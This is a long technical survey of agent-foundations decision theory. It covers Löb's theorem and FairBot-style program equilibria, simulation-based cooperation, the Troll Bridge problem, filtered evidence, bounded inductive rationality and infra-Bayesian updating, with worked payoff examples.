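Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself". If P is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes P true. The proof system can verify this from FairBot's code, so it proves

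$$\Box P \to P$$

By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. FairBot finds that proof, and both copies cooperate.

Two programs that follow FairBot's rule cooperate with each other even if different people wrote them or one has an extra comment in its code. Let A be "the first program cooperates" and B be "the second program cooperates". The first cooperates if B is provable, and the second cooperates if A is provable. If "A and B" is provable, then so are A and B separately, so both programs cooperate and "A and B" is true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B", and both programs cooperate.

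A proof that two FairBots are in equilibrium must also show that neither player would gain by switching programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) does this in an appendix. If the proof system proves only true sentences, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player who switches to a program that defects therefore gets 1 instead of 2, and one who switches to a program that cooperates gets at most 2.

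Löb's theorem led the agent in the earlier example to take $5 instead of $10, but here it helps. Whether it helps or hurts depends on small details of the program. A program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects will defect against a copy of itself, although it sounds more generous than FairBot. Let D be the statement "this program defects against a copy of itself". If D is provable, the program finds the proof and defects, so the system proves □D → D, and by Löb's theorem it proves D. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell drew attention to cases like this in 2022.

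FairBot also misses an easy gain by cooperating with a program that cooperates unconditionally, when it could defect and get 3. Bárász and colleagues therefore describe *PrudentBot*, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof may use an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs the axiom to recognise FairBot as a suitable partner. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that an unconditional defector cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate with that defector.

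These programs are idealisations. FairBot defects if no proof exists, but no real program can always tell that a proof doesn't exist. Critch's 2016 paper therefore limits the search to proofs of at most k characters. Such a program always finishes, but one might expect two of them to defect against each other, because the opponent's search goes through an enormous number of candidates, and a proof that traced all of it would be far longer than k characters.

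Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It implies that two bounded FairBots cooperate once their limits are large enough, because there is a short proof of their cooperation that doesn't trace the search. The bounded programs always finish, but they can still be very slow. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of up to 100 characters to check.

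### Cooperation by simulation

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld found a way for a program to copy its opponent's choice without an endless regress. His program cooperates outright with a small probability e, and otherwise simulates its opponent and does whatever the simulated opponent does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains why this works. When two such programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but every program in the chain has a chance e of cooperating without simulating anything. Eventually one does, and each program above it copies the cooperation. The two programs therefore cooperate with probability 1, after an average of 1/e runs in each chain.

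A player who submits an unconditional defector gets 3 if Oesterheld's program cooperates outright and 1 if it simulates the defector:

$$3e + 1(1-e) = 1 + 2e$$

Cooperating gets 2, so defecting is worse as long as e is below 1/2. Cooperating only some of the time is no better, because a program that cooperates with probability q has an expected payoff of 1 + 2e + q(1 − 2e), which is highest when q = 1. The program also cannot cooperate only in the simulation, because it receives the same input there as in the real game.

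Lowering e from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces a defector's payoff from 1.20 to 1.02 but increases the average length of a chain from 10 runs to 100.

A program that simulates its opponent can also cooperate with one that searches for proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows this for Oesterheld's program and a FairBot that searches for proofs. Let Q be "Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate". If Q is provable, FairBot cooperates, so Oesterheld's program cooperates whether or not it simulates FairBot, and Q is true. The system can prove this implication, so, again by Löb's theorem, it proves Q. Oesterheld's program contains no logic, but the cooperation depends on its opponent proving things about it.

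### A game that stops at random

Kosoy arrived at a similar idea while discussing Demski's comparison of such games with repeated ones. In her version, the two programs receive each other's code and run side by side, and each must have an answer ready at every moment. At each step the game stops with a small probability e. When it stops, the programs' current answers become the players' moves.

A program can then play a form of *tit-for-tat*, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move. Its initial answer is "cooperate". It simulates the other program and, once the simulation produces an answer, switches to that answer. Kosoy stated that two such programs are in equilibrium if the game is unlikely to stop too early.

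To see why early stopping matters, suppose the simulation takes ten steps to produce its first answer and keeps pace after that. An unconditional defector gets 3 if the game stops within the first ten steps and 1 if it stops later. It therefore expects

$$3 - 2(1-e)^{10}$$

With e = 0.01, this is about 1.19, so defecting is worse than cooperating. With e = 0.1, it is about 2.30, and defecting is better.

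The assumption that the simulation keeps pace also matters. Suppose simulating one step of the opponent takes two steps, and e is 0.01. An opponent could cooperate for 100 steps and then switch to defecting, and tit-for-tat would not notice for about another 100 steps. If the game reaches the switch, it has a 63 per cent chance of stopping before tit-for-tat responds, so the defector expects about 2.27 from then on, which is more than 2. Kosoy suggested limiting each program to a fixed amount of memory and giving it direct access to the other program's answers. That would probably solve this problem, because neither program would have to run a slower copy of the other.

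Kosoy's game and Oesterheld's program are similar. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes a more general version of Oesterheld's program as simulating a repeated game, in which a program has probability e of being on the first time step, with no earlier moves to respond to. Oesterheld proved an exact correspondence between the two kinds of game. The rules of Kosoy's game supply the randomness, whereas Oesterheld's programs supply their own. Oesterheld's method therefore has the advantage of working in an ordinary one-off game.

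### What proof still adds

The table compares what each program earns against four opponents, calculated from the rules above. Both simulating programs use e = 0.01, tit-for-tat uses the ten-step delay, and the bounded proof searches are assumed to have large enough limits.

| Program | Copy | Copy with an added comment | Always defects | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares source code | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
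| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Oesterheld's program | 2 | 2 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat with random stopping | 2 | 2 | 0.90 | 2 |

On these figures, simulation does almost as well as FairBot without searching through 10^170 strings. The argument for proof depends on opponents that are hard to run. Suppose an opponent counts to 10^30 and then cooperates. At a billion steps a second, simulating it would take about 30 trillion years, but a short proof can show that the count ends and the program cooperates. If an opponent never finishes, a program that simulates it may not finish either, while a bounded proof search always does.

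This looks like the practical benefit that Kosoy doubted logic could provide. But a TRL agent could run similar programs that count to 10, 1,000 and 100,000, notice that each finishes and then cooperates, and expect the same of the one that counts to 10^30. This would not be a proof, and a programmer could write an opponent that breaks the pattern. However, proof-based programs also have difficulty with complicated opponents, because there may be no proof of an opponent's behaviour short enough to find.

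Simulation is harder with more than two players. With three players, a program that simulates both others starts two more runs whenever it doesn't cooperate outright. If e is 0.1, each run starts 1.8 more on average, so the number of runs tends to grow, and they may never all finish. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can all stop simulating at the same depth. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* uses shared randomness to extend Oesterheld's method to more players and a wider range of equilibria. It also shows that without shared randomness, simulation cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's fragile programs can.

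None of these results explains why players would submit cooperative programs. Two unconditional defectors are also in equilibrium, because neither player can get more than 1 against a defector. Kosoy wanted to study a population of learning agents who meet in pairs for single games and can read each other's code, so that they could learn from experience how to reason about code. She thought agents that try to prove theorems were poorly motivated by comparison.

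Mutual defection may not last if players sometimes try strategies that are slightly worse than the best one. In the random-stopping game above, tit-for-tat gets 0.90 against a defector, where a defector would get 1, but it gets 2 against another tit-for-tat player, where a defector would get 1.19. Tit-for-tat therefore does better once about 11 per cent of opponents use it. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy gives a similar argument for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. She conjectures that in any repeated game between sufficiently complex finite-state programs, occasional departures from the best strategy lead to outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse.

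## Whether an agent loses by ignoring proofs, 2019 to 2023

Programs that simulate their opponents earn nearly as much as programs that prove theorems about them, so games between programs do little to support Demski's case for logic. That case would be stronger if agents that ignore proofs did badly at some decision problem. *Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) describes a problem in which only agents that take proofs seriously do badly. Demski credits its results to Sam Eisenstat.

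### The bridge

An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for what Demski calls a "dumb reason". In the simplest version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

| | Arithmetic is consistent | Arithmetic is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | +10 | −10 |
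| Agent stays | 0 | 0 |

Almost all mathematicians think arithmetic is consistent, so an onlooker would expect anyone who crossed to get +10.

The agent knows its own program and the troll's rule. It looks for proofs of sentences such as "if I cross, I get +10" and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Agents of this design avoid the misleading proof that led an earlier agent to take $5 instead of $10. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent ends up proving B, as follows:

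1. Suppose that arithmetic proves B, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent's program crosses only after finding a proof that crossing gives +10 or 0, since it can always prove that staying gives 0.
3. Arithmetic therefore proves that crossing gives −10 and also that it gives something else, so it proves that the agent does not cross. But the agent does cross, and arithmetic can prove that too, by tracing the program. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
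4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if B is provable, B is true. This reasoning uses only the agent's program and the troll's rule, so arithmetic can carry it out.
6. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves B.

The agent finds the proof of B and stays where it is.

Demski objects to how the agent reasons. He thinks it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't blame it for not crossing, because it acts only on proofs and could never have proved that the bridge was safe, since a consistent system like Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

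One commenter thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane in plain English. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the agent concludes that the bridge will blow up and that it had better stay.

Demski accepted that this isn't obviously mad, and answered with an example from chess. A player sees that moving their queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But they reason that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would get the following moves wrong, so they reject the winning move. The player has treated the move as a sign of incompetence before working out whether it is good. The agent at the bridge does something similar, because its only reason for calling the crossing dumb is an argument that assumes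 it would already have a proof that crossing is bad.

Another commenter pointed out that the proof depends on details of the agent's program, such as what it does when it can prove nothing useful. Demski replied that one can adjust the troll to match. This preserves the result, but it makes Troll Bridge a family of problems, each built around a particular agent, and what counts as a dumb reason varies between them.

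### An agent that can take a risk

The mistake is harder to excuse in an agent that can weigh risks. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0 to anything refutable and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. This expectation is undefined for an action with probability 0, so the agent needs a rule for that case. Demski gives it the *chicken rule*, under which it takes any action it is certain it won't take. If the agent's logic is consistent, the rule also keeps it from proving in advance what it will do, which blocks misleading proofs like the one about the $5.

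The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose it is provable that crossing gives −10. The agent is then certain of this, so it can't prefer crossing. If it crosses, the chicken rule must be the reason, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if it is provable that crossing gives −10, then crossing does give −10. By Löb's theorem, the claim is provable. The agent is certain that crossing gives −10, so it stays.

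If the agent put the chance of an explosion at one in a million, crossing would have an expected utility of about 9.99998. But it treats an explosion as certain if it crosses, so it would stay even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001. This is an outright mistake, and it doesn't depend on how likely the agent thought its logic was to be inconsistent.

Dropping the chicken rule would stop this argument, but it would bring back the misleading proofs, which Demski thinks arise far more often. He concedes that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that theorists may have to accept agents that fail it.

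### Crossing safely for years, then stopping

An agent that learns could find out that the bridge is safe by crossing it. Such agents usually explore by occasionally picking an action at random. Demski regards exploration as a close relative of the chicken rule, because both make an agent take actions it would otherwise be sure to avoid. He therefore has the troll blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. If crossing is provably bad, the agent crosses only because of exploration or the chicken rule. The troll punishes both, so the argument by Löb's theorem applies again.

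Demski applies this to an agent that uses a logical inductor to estimate the payoff of each action, explores occasionally, and faces the bridge repeatedly. The agent may cross for a long time, collecting +10 nearly every time, before it finds the proof and stops crossing.

Suppose the agent explores in 2 per cent of rounds, and crosses in half of those. Before it finds the proof, it earns 0.98 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.7 per round. Afterwards it earns −0.1 per round, because it now crosses only when exploring. It stops choosing to cross solely because of the proof, although every crossing it has chosen has gone well.

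Demski leaves out the proof for this case because it is more complicated. He thinks the argument requires only that the agent respect the proofs it can see, and that it eventually see this one. A commenter doubted that the argument works for agents that can search only finitely many proofs, because Löb's theorem is about a full system such as Peano arithmetic. Critch's version of the theorem for proofs of limited length might help, as it did for bounded FairBots, but one would still have to check each step under those limits.

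An ordinary reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning can learn to cross the bridge. If the troll punishes exploration, a learner that starts pessimistic about the bridge may never learn to cross, because every attempt goes badly. But a learner that starts optimistic crosses by choice, gets +10 and keeps crossing. If the troll also punished anyone who crossed without a record of successful crossings, no learner would get across. Demski sees nothing wrong with a learner that avoids such a bridge, because it could not have done better.

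This is awkward for anyone who wants advanced agents to respect logic. Agents that respect it do not cross, whatever they believed at the start, while a learner that knows nothing of proofs may cross and collect the reward.

### Two ways across

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski looks for an agent that crosses and still moves a statement's probability to 1 when it sees a proof, or to 0 when it sees a refutation. He describes two ways to block the argument but says he hasn't constructed either in detail.

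One way is to loosen the connection between belief and proof, so that an agent with a proof of B is not fully certain of B. The agent might then still cross for a good reason, and "if B is provable, B is true" would no longer hold. Demski finds this approach interesting but unprincipled. An agent whose prices lag behind the proofs gives a bookmaker some free money, so the usual betting arguments favour tightening the connection, and they give no reason to stop just short of the point where the agent fails at the bridge.

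The other way is to let the agent expect different results from an action than the ones it can prove. Eisenstat had long favoured a permissive version, in which almost any beliefs about what would happen if the agent took an action count as rational. The main requirement is that they be right about the action the agent actually takes. If the agent crosses believing that it will get +10, it must get +10. Such an agent can have a proof of B and still expect +10 from crossing.

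Demski thinks this is too permissive. He argues that a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose "what if" expectations about an action differ from its conditional expectations, which are what it expects on learning that it has taken that action. He therefore wants the two to agree in every situation that really arises, but not necessarily in imaginary ones.

This is enough for Troll Bridge. An agent might expect +10 from crossing and 0 from staying on both measures. The argument then supposes that B is provable. Under that supposition, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its "what if" expectation may stay at +10. If it does, the agent crosses because crossing looks good, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets +10. The provability of B no longer implies B, so Löb's theorem does not apply and no proof of B need exist. The agent's conditional expectation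 can then stay at +10 as well, and the two measures differ only in the supposed case.

A troll could punish agents for crossing whenever the two measures differ. Demski replies that this would leave no way to get across, and so nothing to solve, because agents that decide by conditional expectations never cross and the troll would punish all the others.

Demski still has to explain why the two measures should agree in reality if no rule forces them to. A small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in one box and possibly $10 in the other, illustrates the difficulty. An agent might believe that the contents are fixed, so that taking both boxes always gains a dollar. It might instead believe that taking one box gives $10 and taking both gives $1. Suppose the agent takes one box and gets $10. The first belief implies that taking both would have given $11, and the agent will never get evidence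 against this because it didn't take both. In a logical inductor, a trader who bet that taking both would give $1 may never collect.

Conditional bets would help, because they are refunded if the condition turns out false. The two beliefs would then be tested against each other only on actions that the agent takes. But the usual way of building conditional bets in a logical inductor makes them respond to a proof that an action implies a payoff, which brings back the failure at the bridge. Demski wanted conditional bets that don't respond to such proofs. That would mean giving up the standard formula for conditional probability, even for actions whose probability is not 0.

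In 2017 Garrabrant named reasoning about untaken actions as an obstacle for logical-inductor agents, and these proposals show that much of the obstacle remained. An agent that doesn't use proofs avoids one difficulty, because it doesn't need an account of which proofs to disregard.

### What Demski conceded to Kosoy

In the 2021 essay, Demski wrote that solving Troll Bridge meaningfully requires respecting logic, and that infra-Bayesianism, the successor to Kosoy's quasi-Bayesian theory, doesn't do this. In the comments, Kosoy asked him for a specific scenario in which this would cause one of her agents to fail.

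Demski said he had none. He had meant only that it wasn't obvious how to build an interesting Troll Bridge for an agent that doesn't respect logic. He did not think he wanted to argue that such an agent is "defective", or that he could find a decision problem it would do poorly on.

This is a substantial concession. In 2019 Kosoy had asked how respecting logic would earn an agent more reward, and Demski had replied that he expected practice at reasoning to bring such an advantage. By 2021 Demski no longer argued that an agent must respect logic to do well. He thought it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents and other reinforcement learners handle problems like Troll Bridge without difficulty, because they eventually discard any hypothesis that does badly.

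Demski still had one reason to want logic in the theory. He believed that logical reasoning is an important part of rationality, and expected that one could interpret a highly capable reinforcement learner as reasoning logically internally, even if its training algorithm contains no explicit logic. A theory that describes only the training algorithm might then guarantee that the agent crosses the bridge without explaining how it avoids the bad argument. Demski said that anyone interested in reasoning about untaken actions should want this kind of insight, but he did not claim that it was likely to be necessary for making AI systems safe.

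Demski's expectation about how a capable learner works internally is an empirical prediction, and he gives no test for it. If it is wrong, his remaining argument is much weaker as an argument about advanced agents, though a theory of mathematical reasoning would still need logic.

In the same discussion, Kosoy questioned whether being safe from traders is worth having, asking why an agent should care about bets that nobody in its environment can offer it. In her view, good beliefs matter only because they help an agent get what it wants, so the standards for beliefs should come from the standards for action. Demski agreed that this is a weakness of the betting approach, but pointed out that the approach keeps leading to properties that look attractive for other reasons.

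He also offered a goal that logical induction might handle better than Kosoy's theory. Suppose an agent wants only that someone press a certain button at some time. Each day it can put off pressing the button because it is confident that it will do so later, so it may never press it. No finite amount of experience shows that such an agent has failed. Demski sketched an argument that an agent using a logical inductor would eventually press the button. If it never did, its probability that somebody would press the button later could not approach 1, whereas pressing it today would make success certain. Kosoy was sceptical of goals that depend on an endless future, and wanted a rigorous theorem. This may be the best candidate the two found for a task on which logic helps an agent, but the advantage matters only if agents should have goals of this kind.

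### An honest speaker who lists theorems

In 2020 Demski published an argument about *filtered evidence*, which is evidence that somebody has selected. The obvious defence against the selective prover was to consider why a speaker chose to make a claim, but Demski argued that no computable Bayesian can do this in full generality.

Demski's argument concerns a Bayesian listener that hears a series of claims from a speaker and whose probabilities a program can calculate. The listener's hypotheses about the speaker include an efficient program that eventually states every theorem of Peano arithmetic and nothing else. (The program can be efficient even when proofs are long, because it can repeat "1 = 1" while it works on them.) The listener also assumes that the speaker is honest, which for Demski means that if it gives a probability above 50 per cent to the speaker claiming X at some step, it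 also gives X itself a probability above 50 per cent. It never gives both X and "not X" probabilities above 50 per cent.

Suppose the speaker lists the theorems of arithmetic. As the listener hears more claims, it rules out hypotheses that predicted something else, and its confidence in the theorem-listing program rises above 50 per cent. That program states every theorem at some step, so the listener now thinks the speaker will probably claim each one. By the honesty assumption, the listener must give every theorem a probability above 50 per cent, including theorems that the speaker won't reach for a million years. It must give every refutable sentence a probability below 50 per cent. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by calculating the listener's probabilities. But no program can tell them apart in every case, so no listener meets all the conditions.

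The same contradiction arises even for an agent that cares only about the physical world and needs no opinions about arithmetic, because physical machines run programs. Suppose a listener wants to know whether each possible controller of a water valve will first open the valve or close it. The speaker runs all the controllers side by side and announces each result as it comes in. After some number of announcements, the listener is more than 50 per cent confident that the speaker will continue this way. The listener must then already hold the right opinion about every controller that ever acts.

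One of those controllers can be a machine that calculates the listener's opinion of it at that point and does the opposite. If the listener thinks the machine will probably open the valve, the machine closes it, and otherwise the machine opens it. The listener is wrong about this controller in either case, although the conditions require it to be right. (The example idealises the controllers, since a real machine may break down or run out of memory.)

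Setting a deadline removes the contradiction, but the listener then needs a lot of computing time. If it has opinions only about what each controller will do within a day, it can meet every condition by working out the answers. It can't always do this within an hour, though, because a controller could spend that hour working out the listener's opinion and then do the opposite.

A commenter asked why the listener couldn't be confident that the speaker is listing the theorems of arithmetic but be wrong about what those theorems are. For instance, the listener might give a 1 per cent chance that the speaker will claim T, even though T is a theorem. Demski answered that a Bayesian can't do this because it is logically omniscient. If a hypothesis implies that the speaker will claim T, it implies so "now".

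The commenter then attributed the problem to assuming that the listener can reason at once about everything an endless process will output, a familiar theme of MIRI's earlier work, and doubted that honesty or filtered evidence had much to do with it. Demski largely agreed. He said that his post was more useful to orthodox Bayesians than to people who had followed that work, and that as research it would have been better presented as a negative result about Eisenstat's untrollable prior. His argument shows that one can't simply let that prior learn how the speaker chooses what to say and keep the rest of it unchanged.

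This supports the case against logical omniscience more than the case for logic. The listener has to give up either Bayesian updating or some of its opinions. A logical inductor gives up the updating, so it can become confident about the speaker before working out everything the speaker will say. Kosoy's agents with a computer attached could probably avoid the problem too, because they can consider the hypothesis that the speaker follows program P without yet knowing what P outputs. Both kinds of agent have to represent computations they haven't finished, but neither has to contain a theorem prover.

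### Hypotheses that make promises

Two years after his concession, Demski helped develop a theory of choice that handles unfinished computations without giving the agent any rules for proofs. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers an agent that faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it picks one of a finite number of options and gets a reward between 0 and 1. The theory gives no value to the options the agent passes up, so it doesn't need an account of what they would have led to.

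A *hypothesis* in this theory doesn't describe the world. In each round it recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also announces an estimate of the reward it will get. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* has to meet two conditions. The first is that it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If eₜ is its estimate in round t and rₜ is its reward, then

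$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

The second condition is about hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. The agent may ignore such a promise, but if it does so infinitely often, it must have tested the hypothesis and found it wanting. A test is a round in which the agent takes the recommended option. If M is the set of test rounds and hₜ is the promise in round t, the hypothesis's record after T rounds is

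$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t - h_t)$$

This record must fall without limit over time in the rounds when the agent rejects the hypothesis, so the agent can't keep rejecting a hypothesis whose promises are met.

#### Betting on digits of π

In the main example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the agent chooses in round t between a known sum xₜ and a bet that pays the binary digit of π at position 2ᵗ, which is 0 or 1. The agent can't compute these digits, so the environment needs more computing power than the agent to settle the bet. Suppose xₜ alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, and half of the digits are 1s. An agent that always takes the known sum averages 0.5, and so does one that always bets. The sensible policy is to bet when the sum is 0.4 and take the sum when it is 0.6, which averages 0.55.

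One hypothesis always recommends the known sum, xₜ, and promises exactly that amount. The agent always receives the promised amount when it follows this recommendation, so it can turn the hypothesis down only finitely many times, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least xₜ. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent tests it 1,000 times and can't predict the digits, the agent wins about 500 against a promised 490, so the hypothesis's record keeps rising. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same argument applies to promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

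The agent's estimates are therefore eventually at least 0.5 when the sum is 0.4, and at least 0.6 when the sum is 0.6. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must earn at least 0.55 on average. If the digits are unpredictable, it can do this only by following the sensible policy in nearly every round. If a hypothesis recommended the bet with an estimate of 0.6, the total reward over 1,000 tests would be about 100 less than estimated, and the agent could keep rejecting the hypothesis.

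The agent learns to treat an unknown digit of π as a coin toss, much as a logical inductor gives each outcome a probability of 50%. The agent does this without using sentences about π, proofs or probabilities. The theorem behind the example requires the digits to be pseudorandom relative to the agent's computing power.

The promises are essential because average reward alone can make a worse policy look better. Suppose each option is a number that the agent receives if it picks that option. If the agent tries the policy "take the largest" mainly in rounds with only small numbers, and a worse policy mainly in rounds with large ones, the worse policy will have the better average. Promises correct for this because a hypothesis that recommends the largest number and promises that number is accurate in every round.

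#### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In every round each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all the money it has if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose money until they can't bid high enough to win.

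A good hypothesis might go broke through bad luck, so each one also gets an allowance. For example, hypothesis i could get 1/(n·i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to an unlimited sum over time, so it always gets another chance. But the total paid to all hypotheses grows slowly, reaching about 24 after a million rounds. The agent's overestimates can't add up to more than that total, so by then they average at most 0.000024 per round.

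Such an agent needs more computing time than its hypotheses, but only slightly more. If it had the same amount, a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

### What an agent achieves without handling proofs

If one option in every round guarantees a minimum reward, and an efficient program can identify the option and the minimum, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least the average of those minimums. Oesterheld and colleagues apply this to a choice between two options. One pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An omniscient Bayesian would know its own choice in advance and always prefer the other option. Their agent takes the guaranteed 1/2 in nearly every round. It also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

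The guarantee also covers the simplest version of Troll Bridge. Suppose the payoffs are rescaled to 0 for an explosion, 1/2 for staying and 1 for crossing safely. If arithmetic is consistent, crossing always gives 1, so the agent must eventually cross in nearly every round. The argument by Löb's theorem does not apply, because this agent can cross without having proved anything. A troll that also punished the agent for following untested advice could still keep it off the bridge, but that troll would resemble the one that punishes every reinforcement learner.

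Oesterheld and colleagues also use a version of Newcomb's problem to explain why they don't require low regret. The first of two options pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes it, and the second always pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option gets 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, because the second would have paid 1. An agent that always takes the second gets 1/4 and has no regret, so minimising regret here means minimising reward. This kind of regret compares the options while holding p fixed, so the example doesn't count against a standard that compares policies and lets p vary with them.

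Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, although each cares only about the current round. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts the highest payoff gets a bad record if the other agent defects whenever the first agent tests it. But the theory permits many other outcomes, including almost constant defection, so it doesn't explain why agents would cooperate.

In this theory, a hypothesis may search for proofs and base its promises of reward on them. The agent has to take the hypothesis seriously if it keeps those promises, and may ignore it if it doesn't. This is close to what Kosoy had asked for, since the agent judges hypotheses by reward and isn't designed to trust proofs.

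The theory leaves out a good deal that logical induction covers. The agent gets its reward in the same round as its choice, so the theory does not cover a bet on a theorem whose proof arrives on day 2ⁿ. The agent estimates the value of the options it faces, but it does not assign probabilities to sentences in general, and its estimates for related claims need not be coherent. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger criterion could guarantee the coherence that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical inductors, but leave the question open.

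The agent is also short-sighted. It learns to maximise its reward in the present round regardless of the effect on later rounds, so it would not give up 0.1 today to gain 1 tomorrow. Like logical induction, the theory gives guarantees only in the limit. Kosoy's programme aims to cover patient agents and to bound how long learning takes, both of which are outside this theory's scope.

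## Infra-Bayesianism and its treatment of computation, 2020 to 2026

Kosoy's patient agents have to carry on with a plan after learning something halfway through it. Her 2019 agents had incomplete models, and one that reconsidered its choices after each observation could abandon its own plan, so it had to fix its whole policy in advance. In 2020 Alexander Appel set out to collect Kosoy's notes on incomplete models in one short essay, and found that the mathematical details did not work. Kosoy then found a more general object that included her earlier ideas as special cases. The two published the resulting theory, *infra-Bayesianism*, in a series of essays that year, and Filan (2021) interviewed Kosoy about it.

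### Why a set of distributions is hard to update

Kosoy and Appel use a small game to show why it is a mistake to update an incomplete model in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each of its members separately. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". One of two payoff rules applies, and the agent has no probabilities for which one. Under the copying rule, the agent gets 1 for naming the side that shows and 0 otherwise. Under the contrary rule, if the coin shows heads, the agent gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin shows tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says.

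| Policy | Copying rule | Contrary rule | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the side that doesn't show | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

A maximin agent that cannot randomise therefore plans to say "tails" every time.

Suppose the coin shows heads. Both rules gave this a probability of 1/2, so updating them separately doesn't favour either. Saying "heads" pays 1 under the copying rule and 0 under the contrary rule, and saying "tails" does the reverse. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan. A bonus of 0.01 for saying "heads" would be enough to make it do so, although that policy guarantees only 0.255 before the coin is seen, instead of 0.5.

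The agent has forgotten the half of the game in which the coin shows tails. Its plan for that half was worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under the copying rule and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the contrary rule. If it adds these amounts back, saying "heads" is worth 1 under the copying rule and 0.25 under the contrary rule, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75 respectively. The worst cases are again 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so it says "tails" as planned.

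Kosoy and Appel build this correction into the agent's beliefs. They replace each probability distribution μ with a pair (λμ, b), called an *affine measure*, which assigns a reward function f the value

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

The weight λ records how well μ predicted what the agent has seen. The offset b records the reward that the agent expected from histories it has since ruled out. An *infradistribution* is a set of affine measures that meets some technical conditions, and its value for f is the lowest value that any member gives. When the agent observes an event L, each member changes as follows:

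$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\bigr)$$

Here g is the total reward over a whole history, L is 1 in histories where the event happens and 0 in the others, and μL is the part of μ in which the event happens. A final step rescales all the pairs in the same way, which doesn't affect the agent's choice.

The weights matter when the distributions assigned different probabilities to the observation. Suppose distribution A assigned it 0.5 and distribution B assigned it 0.01, and the agent would have received 0.6 had it observed anything else. It now chooses between option x, which yields 1 under A and 0.2 under B, and option y, which yields 0.2 under A and 1 under B.

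| Method of updating | Worst case for x | Worst case for y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule for each member | 0.2 | 0.2 | Tie |
| Weights without offsets | 0.002 | 0.01 | y |
| Weights and offsets | 0.596 | 0.4 | x |

Using the weights without the offsets makes matters worse, because the weights shrink the payoffs under B so much that B sets the worst case for both options. The agent then relies on the distribution that predicted the observation badly. When the offsets are included, the wrong choice lowers the payoff by 0.4 under A and by only 0.008 under B, so the agent chooses x, as it would have planned to do.

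This rule gives the agent *dynamic consistency*, meaning that if one way of continuing looks better than another after an observation, it also looked better from the start. In Kosoy's 2019 version of counterfactual mugging, an agent that waited until Omega asked for money and then applied maximin afresh would refuse to pay. Under the new rule, with the same payoffs, the offset from the heads branch is 0.5 if Murphy, the imaginary opponent, guessed "pay", and 0 if Murphy guessed "refuse". For those two guesses respectively, paying is worth 0.45 or 0.95, and refusing is worth 1.5 or 0. Paying has the better worst case, so the agent pays even if it decides only when asked.

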